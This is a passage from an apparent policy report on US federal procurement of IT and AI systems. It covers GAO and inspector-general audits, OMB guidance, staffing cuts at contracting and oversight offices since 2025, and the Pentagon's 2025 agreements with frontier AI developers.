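| Vague multiyear terms | Yes: CMS signed before it had settled basic requirements | Partly: VA bought an existing product, but the contract gave it too little control over outages | Mostly: contracts often lacked clear deliverables, though not all were long |
| Single-vendor award | Yes, after limited competition | Yes, without competition | Yes, at first without competition |
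| Weak buyer capacity | Yes: high turnover and unclear authority | Yes: weak cost estimates and no independent assessment | Yes: poor records and little control of invoices |
| Other important causes | Legal deadline and no clear leader | Scale of the rollout and poor preparation of users | Pandemic and unclear roles |

All three conditions were present to some degree in each case, so the cases cannot show how much harm each one does by itself.

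The deadline probably did more damage to HealthCare.gov than the contract did. CMS could not have written precise requirements in September 2011, because it was still writing the regulations and did not know until early 2013 how many states would take part. Waiting for that information would have left about nine months to build the system. A tighter contract for the full system would have required officials to guess, though CMS could have planned a much smaller first version. CMS then made the situation worse by ignoring repeated warnings and failing to seriously consider a delay.

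Poor management also explains most of what went wrong with ArriveCAN. Clearer deliverables would have helped, but officials paid invoices without checking them and might not have enforced better terms.

The contract matters more in VA's case. VA had no legal deadline, and it stopped most of the rollout for three years when patients were at risk. But its original contract gave it too little control over outages, and its choice of a single supplier makes leaving harder as more hospitals switch. VA can still fall back on VistA at roughly 150 sites. If the rollout finishes in 2031, VA will not have that alternative when it next negotiates with Oracle.

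## What auditors found in government purchases of AI

Even an agency that knows exactly what it wants from an AI system can struggle to write those requirements into a contract, because the supplier may replace the model after signing and officials often lack good tests for either version. Auditors have only recently begun to examine how agencies handle these problems. Their most detailed account is GAO's April 2026 review.

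GAO's auditors studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for other agencies. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who managed them. The purchases included face matching at airports, software that helps detect seizures, and a tool that analyzes veterans' benefit claims. GAO also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, whose standards institute, NIST, works on AI testing.

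Officials at all five agencies described the same six problems:

- too little access to technical experts
- uncertainty over rights to data and intellectual property
- purchasing procedures too slow for AI
- poorly defined requirements and contract terms
- difficulty testing AI before and after the award
- unpredictable prices and total costs

GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they do not represent federal AI buying as a whole. All five agencies had every problem on GAO's list, partly because of how GAO compiled it. GAO kept the problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them, and then checked that all five had them, so a serious problem at a single agency would not have made the list. The review shows how problems arise in AI purchases, but it does not measure how common or costly they are.

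### Maven's missing requirements

The Pentagon first funded Maven, its AI targeting program, without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The suppliers were supposed to deliver software in small weekly steps, which lets a buyer correct mistakes early, but only if the contract gives officials a standard to check each delivery against. Maven's early contracts had no such standard, so officials could not enforce the weekly deliverables.

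Tech Inquiry, a group that researches government contracts, lists five Project Maven awards from September 2018 to February 2020: three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined whether officials had monitored these awards properly, and MeriTalk reported that they had. The contracting officer had appointed a representative, who worked with a technical monitor from the Maven team.

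This finding and what officials later told GAO can both be true, although they seem inconsistent. The inspector general tested whether officials followed purchasing rules and contract terms, and officials can easily monitor a contract correctly when it requires little.

The Maven team had not written down how it monitored suppliers. The inspector general warned of lapses as the program grew and staff left, according to Defense One (2022). C4ISRNET, a defense technology publication, reported recommendations that the team formalize its procedures and that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider whether other programs could use them.

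Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now manages Maven, told GAO that they add metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several AI suppliers small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. Lawyers, program staff and contracting staff met for two days to work on data rights, but officials said afterwards that they still needed more training.

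Maven's officials started with loose contract terms and tightened them as they learned more, which fits contract theory. But they had access to computer scientists, software engineers and testing specialists, whom many offices lack. GAO also relied on officials' own descriptions of the improvement and did not measure whether the later contracts produced better results.

### Terms that officials could not add later

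The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. It could not award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines, so it placed an order under an existing one. That limited the contract terms on AI that officials could include, and they could not require the supplier to test the product after the award.

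FEMA also bought a tool that assesses building damage from aerial images. Officials did not obtain certain data rights when they awarded the contract, so they could not share the tool's results with other federal agencies or with states. This makes the results much less useful, because disaster recovery depends on those partners.

FEMA had a good reason for its shortcut. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, and that an agency buying at this pace is no longer buying innovation. Excellent testing terms do little good if the product is obsolete when the agency signs the contract. The better remedy is to add testing and data terms to the existing contracts that agencies use when they need to buy quickly.

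Agencies sometimes receive AI they did not request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not required. An agency can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warned that accepting AI without suitable terms increases the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability.

A shortage of experts can weaken a contract before anyone signs it. Officials buying VA's claims tool struggled to decide how to compare bids because they had too little technical expertise. They also found that VA's standard security terms didn't adequately protect veterans' information, and had to develop stronger ones.

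### Why AI is hard to specify and accept

Acceptance tests for ordinary software rely on the product staying much the same until the customer installs an update. Suppliers of AI services can change the underlying model at any time unless the contract forbids it. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier installs a new model, and the share of claims that reach the right queue rises from 96 to 97 percent, still above the required 95 percent. But accuracy on handwritten claims, which make up a twentieth of the total, falls from 94 to 80 percent. Officials will notice this drop only if they test handwritten claims separately.

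A model's accuracy can also fall when the model stays the same but its inputs change. FEMA officials found that their damage tool had trouble telling different kinds of dwellings apart, and they expected it to make more mistakes in regions that looked different from its training images. So a successful test in one state would have been weak evidence of how the tool would perform after a disaster in another.

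NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. Each agency therefore has to design tests around its own work. This requires data scientists and engineers, who all five agencies said were hard to get.

Agencies usually buy AI as a continuing service. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm. This makes specification even harder, because an agency can set a minimum score for an algorithm, but it is much harder to define how hard a supplier must work on a problem that nobody foresaw. Hart and colleagues' model predicts that suppliers will save money on this kind of quality.

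### The Army's license offer and USAi

The Army wanted AI to help with targeting on the XM-30, its planned infantry combat vehicle. It received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. GAO put the cost of licenses for the whole fleet at more than $500 million a year, excluding the vehicles themselves. The Army rejected these terms and began to look for cheaper ways to license the software.

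Rejecting the offer was much easier before the vehicles depended on the software than it would have been at a renewal. The offer shows only what one supplier was willing to ask, so it doesn't establish what such software normally costs. Other buyers may not learn the full cost in time. Army officials on another AI project told GAO that agencies often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running.

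GSA tried a different pricing method for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies. It chose to pay for usage instead of buying a license for every employee, because it expected most employees to use the tools only lightly. Suppose the benefits agency has 5,000 employees, a license costs $300 a year, and usage pricing costs $1,000 a year for a heavy user and $30 for a light user.

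| | Licenses for everyone | Payment for usage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 heavy users | $1.5 million | $635,000 |
| 2,500 heavy users | $1.5 million | $2,575,000 |

Usage pricing saves money when few people use a tool, but the bill grows as use increases. An agency that pays this way needs a spending limit and someone to track spending against it.

USAi's staff regularly run the same tests on rival models. They told GAO that they need the results to judge whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. Access to several models should also make it easier to leave a supplier that falls behind. A senior GSA official compared the AI market to the early search engine market and warned against committing to a supplier that could lose its lead as AltaVista did.

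GSA launched USAi in August 2025 at no charge and introduced a platform fee plus usage costs in September 2026. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had not answered questions about the details. Some of GSA's separate deals with AI developers also changed. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) described a similar move from a flat fee to usage pricing.

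In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that agencies still save months because GSA handles the purchasing and testing. This is plausible, since a small agency could hardly test every leading model itself. But Palmer is on the platform's own staff, and a shared test of general ability cannot replace a test on the agency's own claims.

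### The government's instructions to AI buyers

The main guidance for civilian buyers is memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It requires agencies to assemble a team with the relevant expertise and, as far as practicable, to test products before choosing one. Contracts must also bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Several other terms address the difficulty of accepting a product that changes, but not all of them are mandatory:

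| Contract term | Status in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system | Required |
| The contract reduces vendor lock-in, for example through portable data | Required, but agencies choose the method |
| The supplier cannot see the data used for the agency's independent tests | Recommended |
| A new version must meet performance standards, or the supplier must restore the old one | Encouraged |
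| The supplier must give notice before adding AI features | Agencies should consider it |

The advice to keep test data secret is sound because it makes it harder for a supplier to tune its product to the test. The terms on new versions are also optional, even though new versions make an acceptance test outdated, so an agency can follow every mandatory instruction and still have no contractual right to return to the model it tested.

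The memorandum does not cover AI for national security systems, which probably excludes Maven and the Army's targeting software. It also exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, so a chatbot added to maintenance software might not be covered.

The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to options exercised after that date. The newest contract GAO reviewed dates from February 2025, so its review describes the problems OMB was trying to solve but cannot show whether the memorandum works. The review does show what agencies would need to follow the memorandum. Officials are expected to take "a more active role in performance monitoring," which will be difficult for an office without data scientists even if its contract has the right clauses.

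Officials told GAO that vetted standard terms would help. GSA proposed a standard AI clause in June 2026. Suppliers objected to it in many of the more than 75 comments GSA received, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, said it could not answer for models it did not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the clause would exclude open models, which anyone can download, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and no way to meet its terms.

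These companies have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but when an agency buys through a platform, the developer that can change the model may indeed not have signed the contract. A strict clause could still work if the platform provider had to choose models whose developers accept suitable terms. That would give the agency fewer models to choose from, and some suppliers warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA instead.

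### Lessons that nobody wrote down

OMB wants agencies to share contract terms, prices and other useful material through an online repository run by GSA. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it studied systematically recorded lessons from buying AI. Officials explained that their departments' policies did not require it.

VA, for example, tried a tool called SoKat that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. In January 2023 it retired the tool before fully deploying it, because the improvement over existing products did not justify the extra cost. That was a sensible decision, but VA recorded no lessons from it, even though it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

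FEMA also kept no record of what it had told its supplier about the damage tool's trouble with different dwellings. It then chose to use the supplier for another 12 months, and other FEMA staff could have relied on the tool in that time without knowing about its weakness. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both the damage tool and the planning tool. GAO does not say why, so the retirements are not evidence that the contract terms caused either tool to fail.

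GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require officials to record lessons and send them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO lists the recommendations as open but doesn't say when it last checked them. It changes a recommendation's status only after confirming what the agency did, so some of the work may already be under way.

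The Pentagon's earlier record is a reason to doubt that it will move quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended department-wide guidance on buying AI, followed by guidance for the Army, Navy and Air Force. By May 2025 the Pentagon had drafted a decision aid but had not finished the guidance, and the services were waiting for it before completing their own. A toolkit with standard contract language, planned in a June 2022 strategy, was still under development in September 2025.

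### Newer audits of AI tools

Inspectors general have begun to examine AI tools that agencies already use. The most useful of these audits for buyers is VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built itself, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff use them to draft clinical notes and summarize patients' treatment. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an internal prompt-sharing application, and 79 were clinical.

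OMB requires extra safeguards, such as testing before use, for "high-impact" AI. This category includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. VA applied the label to a specialized tool for writing clinical notes but not to the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results. A general-purpose product can thus avoid controls that a specialized one must meet, because the agency approves it for office work and employees then find more serious uses for it.

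The inspectors could not determine how much harm, if any, the chat tools had caused, because VA had no way to trace which medical records contained AI-generated text. VA agreed to two of the three recommendations and accepted the third in principle. It also began working with the Defense Health Agency on a way to report safety problems involving AI.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had trouble measuring a much simpler product. Its collections chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), found that the IRS made the accompanying live chat service permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. In July 2025 the IRS asked the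 supplier to find out why the system was miscalculating the length of chats, which may have caused the error, but neither had found the answer by December. The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations. The case is weak evidence about advanced AI, but it suggests that some agencies would struggle with the continuous monitoring that M-25-22 requires.

Two audits from September 2026 found gaps in how agencies classify and document AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the same tax watchdog found inconsistent IRS records of data-quality checks on the agency's high-impact models. The Small Business Administration's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better identification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Poor records leave officials with little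 evidence to use against a supplier whose model works badly, though they do not prove that a model works badly.

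## Staffing of contracting and oversight offices since 2025

Agencies signed most of the contracts in these audits before the staff cuts of 2025. That year the Trump administration restricted hiring, dismissed some employees and offered most of the others months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that 22 large agencies lost more than 11 percent of their employees between December 2024 and January 2026, a net loss of nearly 256,000 people. The effect on procurement depends on how many of those who left wrote contracts, checked suppliers' work or audited the results.

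### The missing count of contracting officers

There is no good published count of the federal contracting officers who have left since 2025. GAO sorted departures into broad groups, such as professional, administrative and clerical, that do not separate contracting officers from other office staff. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management added a tool that lets the public build tables from its workforce data, which researchers may be able to use to count the departures. That count would not measure how many contracts each officer handles.

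GAO's figures for whole agencies give a rough idea of where the losses fell:

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 778,188 | 695,248 | -10.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | -7.3% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | -0.9% |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | -26.1% |
| Health and Human Services | 93,035 | 74,795 | -19.6% |
| State | 31,648 | 27,403 | -13.4% |
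| GSA | 13,391 | 8,467 | -36.8% |

Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, said in February 2026 that the agency's acquisition workforce had shrunk by 30 percent in a year, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul* (2026). If the workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have 43 percent more work. GSA lost both longtime leaders and entry-level staff, and Koses suggested that the entry-level losses might matter more because the agency now has to train a new generation.

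Military buyers describe similar losses less precisely. The Space Force lost nearly 14 percent of its civilians, about 780 people, and was trying to rebuild its contracting staff in January 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *Space Forces acquisition arm races to rebuild contracting workforce after civilian cuts* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*, one leader said many experienced people were due to retire anyway, but thought the resignation offer had probably led more to leave.

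Across the 22 agencies in GAO's data, 83 percent of employees who left resigned or retired, so agencies had limited control over which skills they lost. An office could lose its only engineer to a better job offer.

Technical advice has become scarcer too. Defense One (2026) reported that 19,519 people in federal IT, computer science, data science and similar jobs left between January 20 and the end of 2025, a net loss of 17,228 after hiring. The administration wants to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists through U.S. Tech Force, which would replace about 6 percent of the net loss. Agencies told GAO that they already had too few technical experts for the AI contracts in its April 2026 review, all of which they had signed by February 2025.

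Overwork was a problem long before these cuts. Tillipman and Schooner, two scholars of procurement law, trace it to reductions that Congress began ordering in 1989, which eventually shrank the defense acquisition workforce by about half. Homeland Security kept nearly all its staff in 2025, but 41 of the 55 program managers, contracting officers and contracting officer's representatives whom GAO interviewed there said heavy workload was their biggest challenge. The department had reported that hiring for such jobs took 3 to 18 months.

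Statistical studies found that busier offices write weaker contracts, but they measured fairly small differences in staffing, so simply multiplying their estimates would not reliably predict the effect of a 30 percent cut. The effects of the 2025 departures will also be hard to isolate because the purchasing rules changed in the same year.

### Cuts at the Pentagon

The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, or about 10 percent, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026). GAO, which counted employees from a different starting total and into January 2026, found a drop of about 83,000. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the cuts were part of an effort to "streamline the Federal workforce."

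According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense may not legally cut planned civilian staffing without analyzing the effects on seven areas, including readiness and workload. *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), a law firm's summary of GAO's findings, reports that parts of the department did some analysis in 2025, but that its quality and scope varied considerably and it often did not cover all seven areas. The firm warned contractors to expect continued delays in procurement and contract administration.

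According to MeriTalk, officials said the cuts had brought some early benefits, including better organization, but had also strained capacity. The department had approved about 53,200 deferred resignations and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years. Without a proper analysis, it cannot easily tell whether the benefits outweigh the strain. GAO found that the fiscal 2026 budget request nonetheless included plans for more civilian reductions.

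The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. The office had 173 weapons programs to oversee that year, or about 1.4 for each of the 126 posts, some of which were administrative. With 30 posts, it would have nearly six programs for each. The office has since regained some staff.

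GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's oversight capacity. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The officers warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, and that the military services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

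These officers have an interest in defending their own office, and GAO's findings do not identify a particular weapon whose faults were missed because of the cuts. But undocumented faults are hard to count. Congress made funding to buy the Army headset conditional on such tests, and that condition protects the government only if someone is available to oversee them. In June 2026 the office was still analyzing whether its staff matched its workload.

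### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. One CDAO division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, according to an October 2026 GAO review. Contracting officers who buy AI often need help with these tasks.

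A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist, and the office had filled three of them by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's report. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganization that had moved the CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 Responsible AI plan.

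The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were busy with other priorities, such as a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others were handling AI while it built its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet, so GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. The gap began before the administration changed, so the 2025 staff cuts cannot fully explain it.

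GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI principles | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
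| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| An oversight body | Nine had set one up or begun to |

Most respondents had an oversight body, but several lacked requirements for such a body to enforce. An Air Force respondent added that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where some of the most sensitive systems presumably run.

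The survey covers ten of at least 378 AI uses, and GAO cautioned that it does not represent the rest. Some respondents may have found no operational risks because their projects were simple or at an early stage. It is more worrying that three did not know about monitoring, since a department can hardly hold a supplier to a standard after deployment if the people responsible for the system do not know whether anyone will monitor it.

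The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. GAO lists both as open. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration.

### Inspectors general and rushed contract reviews

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Defense, State and Veterans Affairs. He did not first give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials.

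The offices continued to publish critical audits. In 2026 inspectors general criticized VA's chat tools, the tax agency's chatbots and the Army's use of emergency contracts. The dismissals did not end independent auditing, but they may have made it more cautious, since an inspector general who expects to be fired over an embarrassing finding has a reason to choose safer subjects. That caution would be hard to detect, because the public rarely learns about audits that an office decided not to start.

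The administration's effort to cancel contracts also put contracting staff under time pressure. An executive order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their existing contracts and grants. Watchdog reports in 2026 described rushed contract reviews at the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), although VA generally followed the rules for terminating contracts.

That finding counts in VA's favor, since hurried officials could easily have skipped required steps. It is weaker evidence that VA chose the right contracts to end, because an agency can follow every termination rule and still cancel a service it needs. Identifying those services takes time and knowledge of the work, and the reviews left officials short of time.

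### Fewer rules and central buying

The administration argues that the government can manage with fewer staff if it removes unnecessary work. It has cut the FAR by about a quarter (nearly 484 pages) and is moving common purchases from individual agencies to GSA. GSA's second-in-command, Lynch, said in April 2026 that the agency had lost staff but not slowed down, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026).

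There is a good case for parts of this plan. If twenty agencies want the same chatbot, one team can negotiate the price and data terms for all of them. A supplier that could ignore a small agency also has to take the whole government more seriously. The UK's National Audit Office recommended a government-wide approach to large technology suppliers for similar reasons.

Agencies have also duplicated one another's work. Until 2026 the health department ran its own IT contracts that the whole government could use, alongside GSA's. It canceled a planned successor, CIO-SP4. Federal News Network's *CIO-SP4 post-mortem* (2026) reported that the official in charge said a review had found many of the same services and contractors elsewhere. *HHS to Sunset All NITAAC GWACs in October* (Smith, 2026) reported that the department planned to end its remaining contracts of this kind on October 29 and shift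 the buying to GSA.

Whether these changes make up for the lost staff depends on how much time they save. Suppose the benefits agency has ten contracting officers who each handle 50 purchases a year, and three of them leave. The other seven can still handle all 500 purchases with the same care if simpler rules cut the time each purchase takes by 30 percent. Alternatively, the agency can send 150 purchases to GSA, but GSA then needs staff to handle them unless it can combine them with other agencies' orders. The benefits agency still has to decide what it needs and check what it receives.

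Nobody has published a figure for how much time the shorter FAR saves, and at first it created more work. Officials wrote the new text in five and a half months and then had one month to explain it. Koses said in February 2026 that GSA was "not there" yet in retraining its staff, some of whom had to unlearn habits of 10, 20 or 30 years. The new approach also relies less on templates. That should help a skilled officer who knows which protections a purchase needs, but a beginner may leave out a clause that the old template would have supplied.

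Based on Lynch's figures, efficiency gains appear to have replaced only a small part of the labor GSA lost. GSA wants to free a million staff hours from low-value tasks and had identified about 400,000 by April 2026. If these are hours per year, 400,000 equals the work of about 200 full-time employees, and a million equals the work of about 500. GSA lost more than 4,900 people in 2025. Many of them worked on buildings rather than procurement, so the comparison overstates the gap for buyers, though the gap is still large. Better AI tools could raise the savings, and the head of GSA's buying arm suggested in August 2025 that they might transform the FAR overhaul.

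GSA's ability to take on other agencies' purchases is also in doubt. In March 2025 its leaders told staff that the agency would "quadruple" in size and manage about $400 billion in procurement, according to Washington Technology's *GSA to ‘quadruple' in size to centralize procurement across the government* (2025). By January 2026 its workforce had shrunk by more than a third. It hired 232 people in 2025, while 5,180 left.

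The agency has since changed course. In November 2026, its buying arm aimed to hire 1,000 employees, with an emphasis on entry-level staff (Robles 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). This would help with the shortage of junior staff that Koses described. But new recruits will need years to replace experienced negotiators, and the experienced staff who remain will have to supervise them.

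GSA's buildings arm lost 45 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and November 2025 without any workforce planning beforehand, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). It later invited 400 laid-off employees to return and set out to hire 400 more people. One employee said that the office had lost nearly half its staff "but retained 100% of the work." In November 2026 GSA's inspector general reported that the remaining staff did not clearly understand the requirements for handling sensitive contracting information (Will, *Government’s landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information*, 2026). The buildings arm does not buy AI, but GSA now buys much of it for other agencies.

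GSA's inspector general found that the agency's buying arm lacked effective processes for keeping product data accurate in its pricing systems, according to *GSA OIG Flags FAS Product Data Gaps in Pricing System* (Jamison, 2026). Wrong manufacturer names and part numbers make prices harder to compare, and price comparison is one of the main reasons to buy centrally. The problem probably matters less for AI, where a few well-known companies sell most of the leading models.

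The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is centralizing on a smaller scale by merging the contracting offices of its three main branches, and originally aimed to finish by the end of September 2026. In May, GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2026) found that VA still had no full reorganization plan and recommended that it work out which staff it needed. According to U.S. Medicine, VA had already cut its contracting staff by then, but GAO thought the department could still identify the most important skills and fill the gaps.

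For AI, central buying is most useful before an agency signs a contract, when GSA can compare prices, run common tests and insist on standard terms. It helps much less afterwards, when someone has to notice, for example, that a new model handles handwritten claims badly and make the supplier fix it. That work has to stay with people who know the claims, and agencies that have lost technical staff will find it harder even if GSA negotiates an excellent contract.

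## What federal agreements with frontier AI developers say

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon lost about a tenth of its civilian staff that year. The public learned little about what the companies had promised until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the news site obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The government blacked out many passages, but the rest shows what kinds of work it ordered.

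### Four prototype agreements

All four are prototype other transaction agreements (OTAs). The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced that it wanted "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas." An agentic system carries out a series of steps, such as booking a trip, instead of only suggesting a plan. The award notices in the Department of War's daily contract list, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), were as broad as the announcement. They describe each company as developing prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in both warfighting and office work.

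The notice describes the deals as fixed-amount agreements, so the two sides set the price in advance. By Bajari and Tadelis's reasoning, a fixed price is risky for a complex product with vague requirements. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead described the deals as indefinite-quantity contracts, which would have let officials write new requirements into each order.

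The July notice lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC but does not mention xAI. AIQ Phase is apparently the company behind xAI's award, since the CDAO named xAI as a winner the same day. Two months later, DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that no contracting records about the deals were online, although the July notice was online.

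### How the Pentagon chose the companies

Federal award data list all four agreements as awarded competitively through a program solicitation open to any company. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry for OpenAI's agreement, lists the number of bidders as "not applicable," so the public can't tell how many companies applied or how officials compared them. All four entries, including Google's, also record significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, which is enough to qualify for a prototype OTA.

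The choice of xAI drew the most questions. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at the CDAO who helped negotiate its AI deals, told NBC News that planning had begun under the Biden administration and that nobody had spoken to xAI by the time Parham left in March 2025. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, announced a letter asking whether officials had discussed the contract with Elon Musk, xAI's owner, while he worked for the government. The letter also asked what work the contract covered and who would be accountable for failures. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department replies to members of Congress directly.

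Parham's account shows that xAI joined late, but not that it received improper help. After Parham left, officials had about four months to evaluate the company properly, but they have not published any record of doing so.

It is also unclear how the Pentagon tested the four companies' models before signing. When DefenseScoop asked, a defense official replied that the department would assess risks "as part of" the prototyping. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, thought the official should have committed to working closely with the companies on testing. Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because the government could test a model much more thoroughly if it had the weights. Anthropic said it does not share its weights, and the other three companies did not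 respond.

There is a reasonable case for testing during a prototype project, since prototypes are partly meant for testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, replied that even experiments can be risky. For instance, if the Pentagon trains a model on sensitive military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. This risk is a reason to do some testing before the companies receive such data, even if tests of military usefulness come later.

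### About $8 million in recorded commitments

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the known commitments are about 1 percent of that:

| Agreement | Ceiling in the official notice | Recorded commitment | Record last changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
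| AIQ Phase (apparently xAI) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |

The last three rows come from HigherGov's entries *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic), *HQ08832590013* (Google) and *HQ08832590015* (AIQ Phase). Each entry reproduces the official notice with its $200 million value, but HigherGov's field for the agreement's maximum value lists only about $2 million. A researcher who relied on that field alone would miss the $200 million ceiling, but would greatly overstate the commitment by relying on press releases.

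OpenAI's record shows that the Pentagon added one dollar and extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. The released documents show that the Pentagon expanded OpenAI's work in February 2026, before the record last changed. The Pentagon may have paid for the extra work through another agreement, it may not have committed the money yet, or the record may be wrong. The last explanation is plausible because GAO found that the Pentagon had mislabeled most of its follow-on OTA production contracts.

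These records also leave out other spending. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed its own one-year agreement with OpenAI for training on an AI platform and committed $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than the recorded commitment under any of the four well-known agreements. Military staff also use the companies' models through other suppliers' software, including Maven, and these records do not show the developers' share of those contracts.

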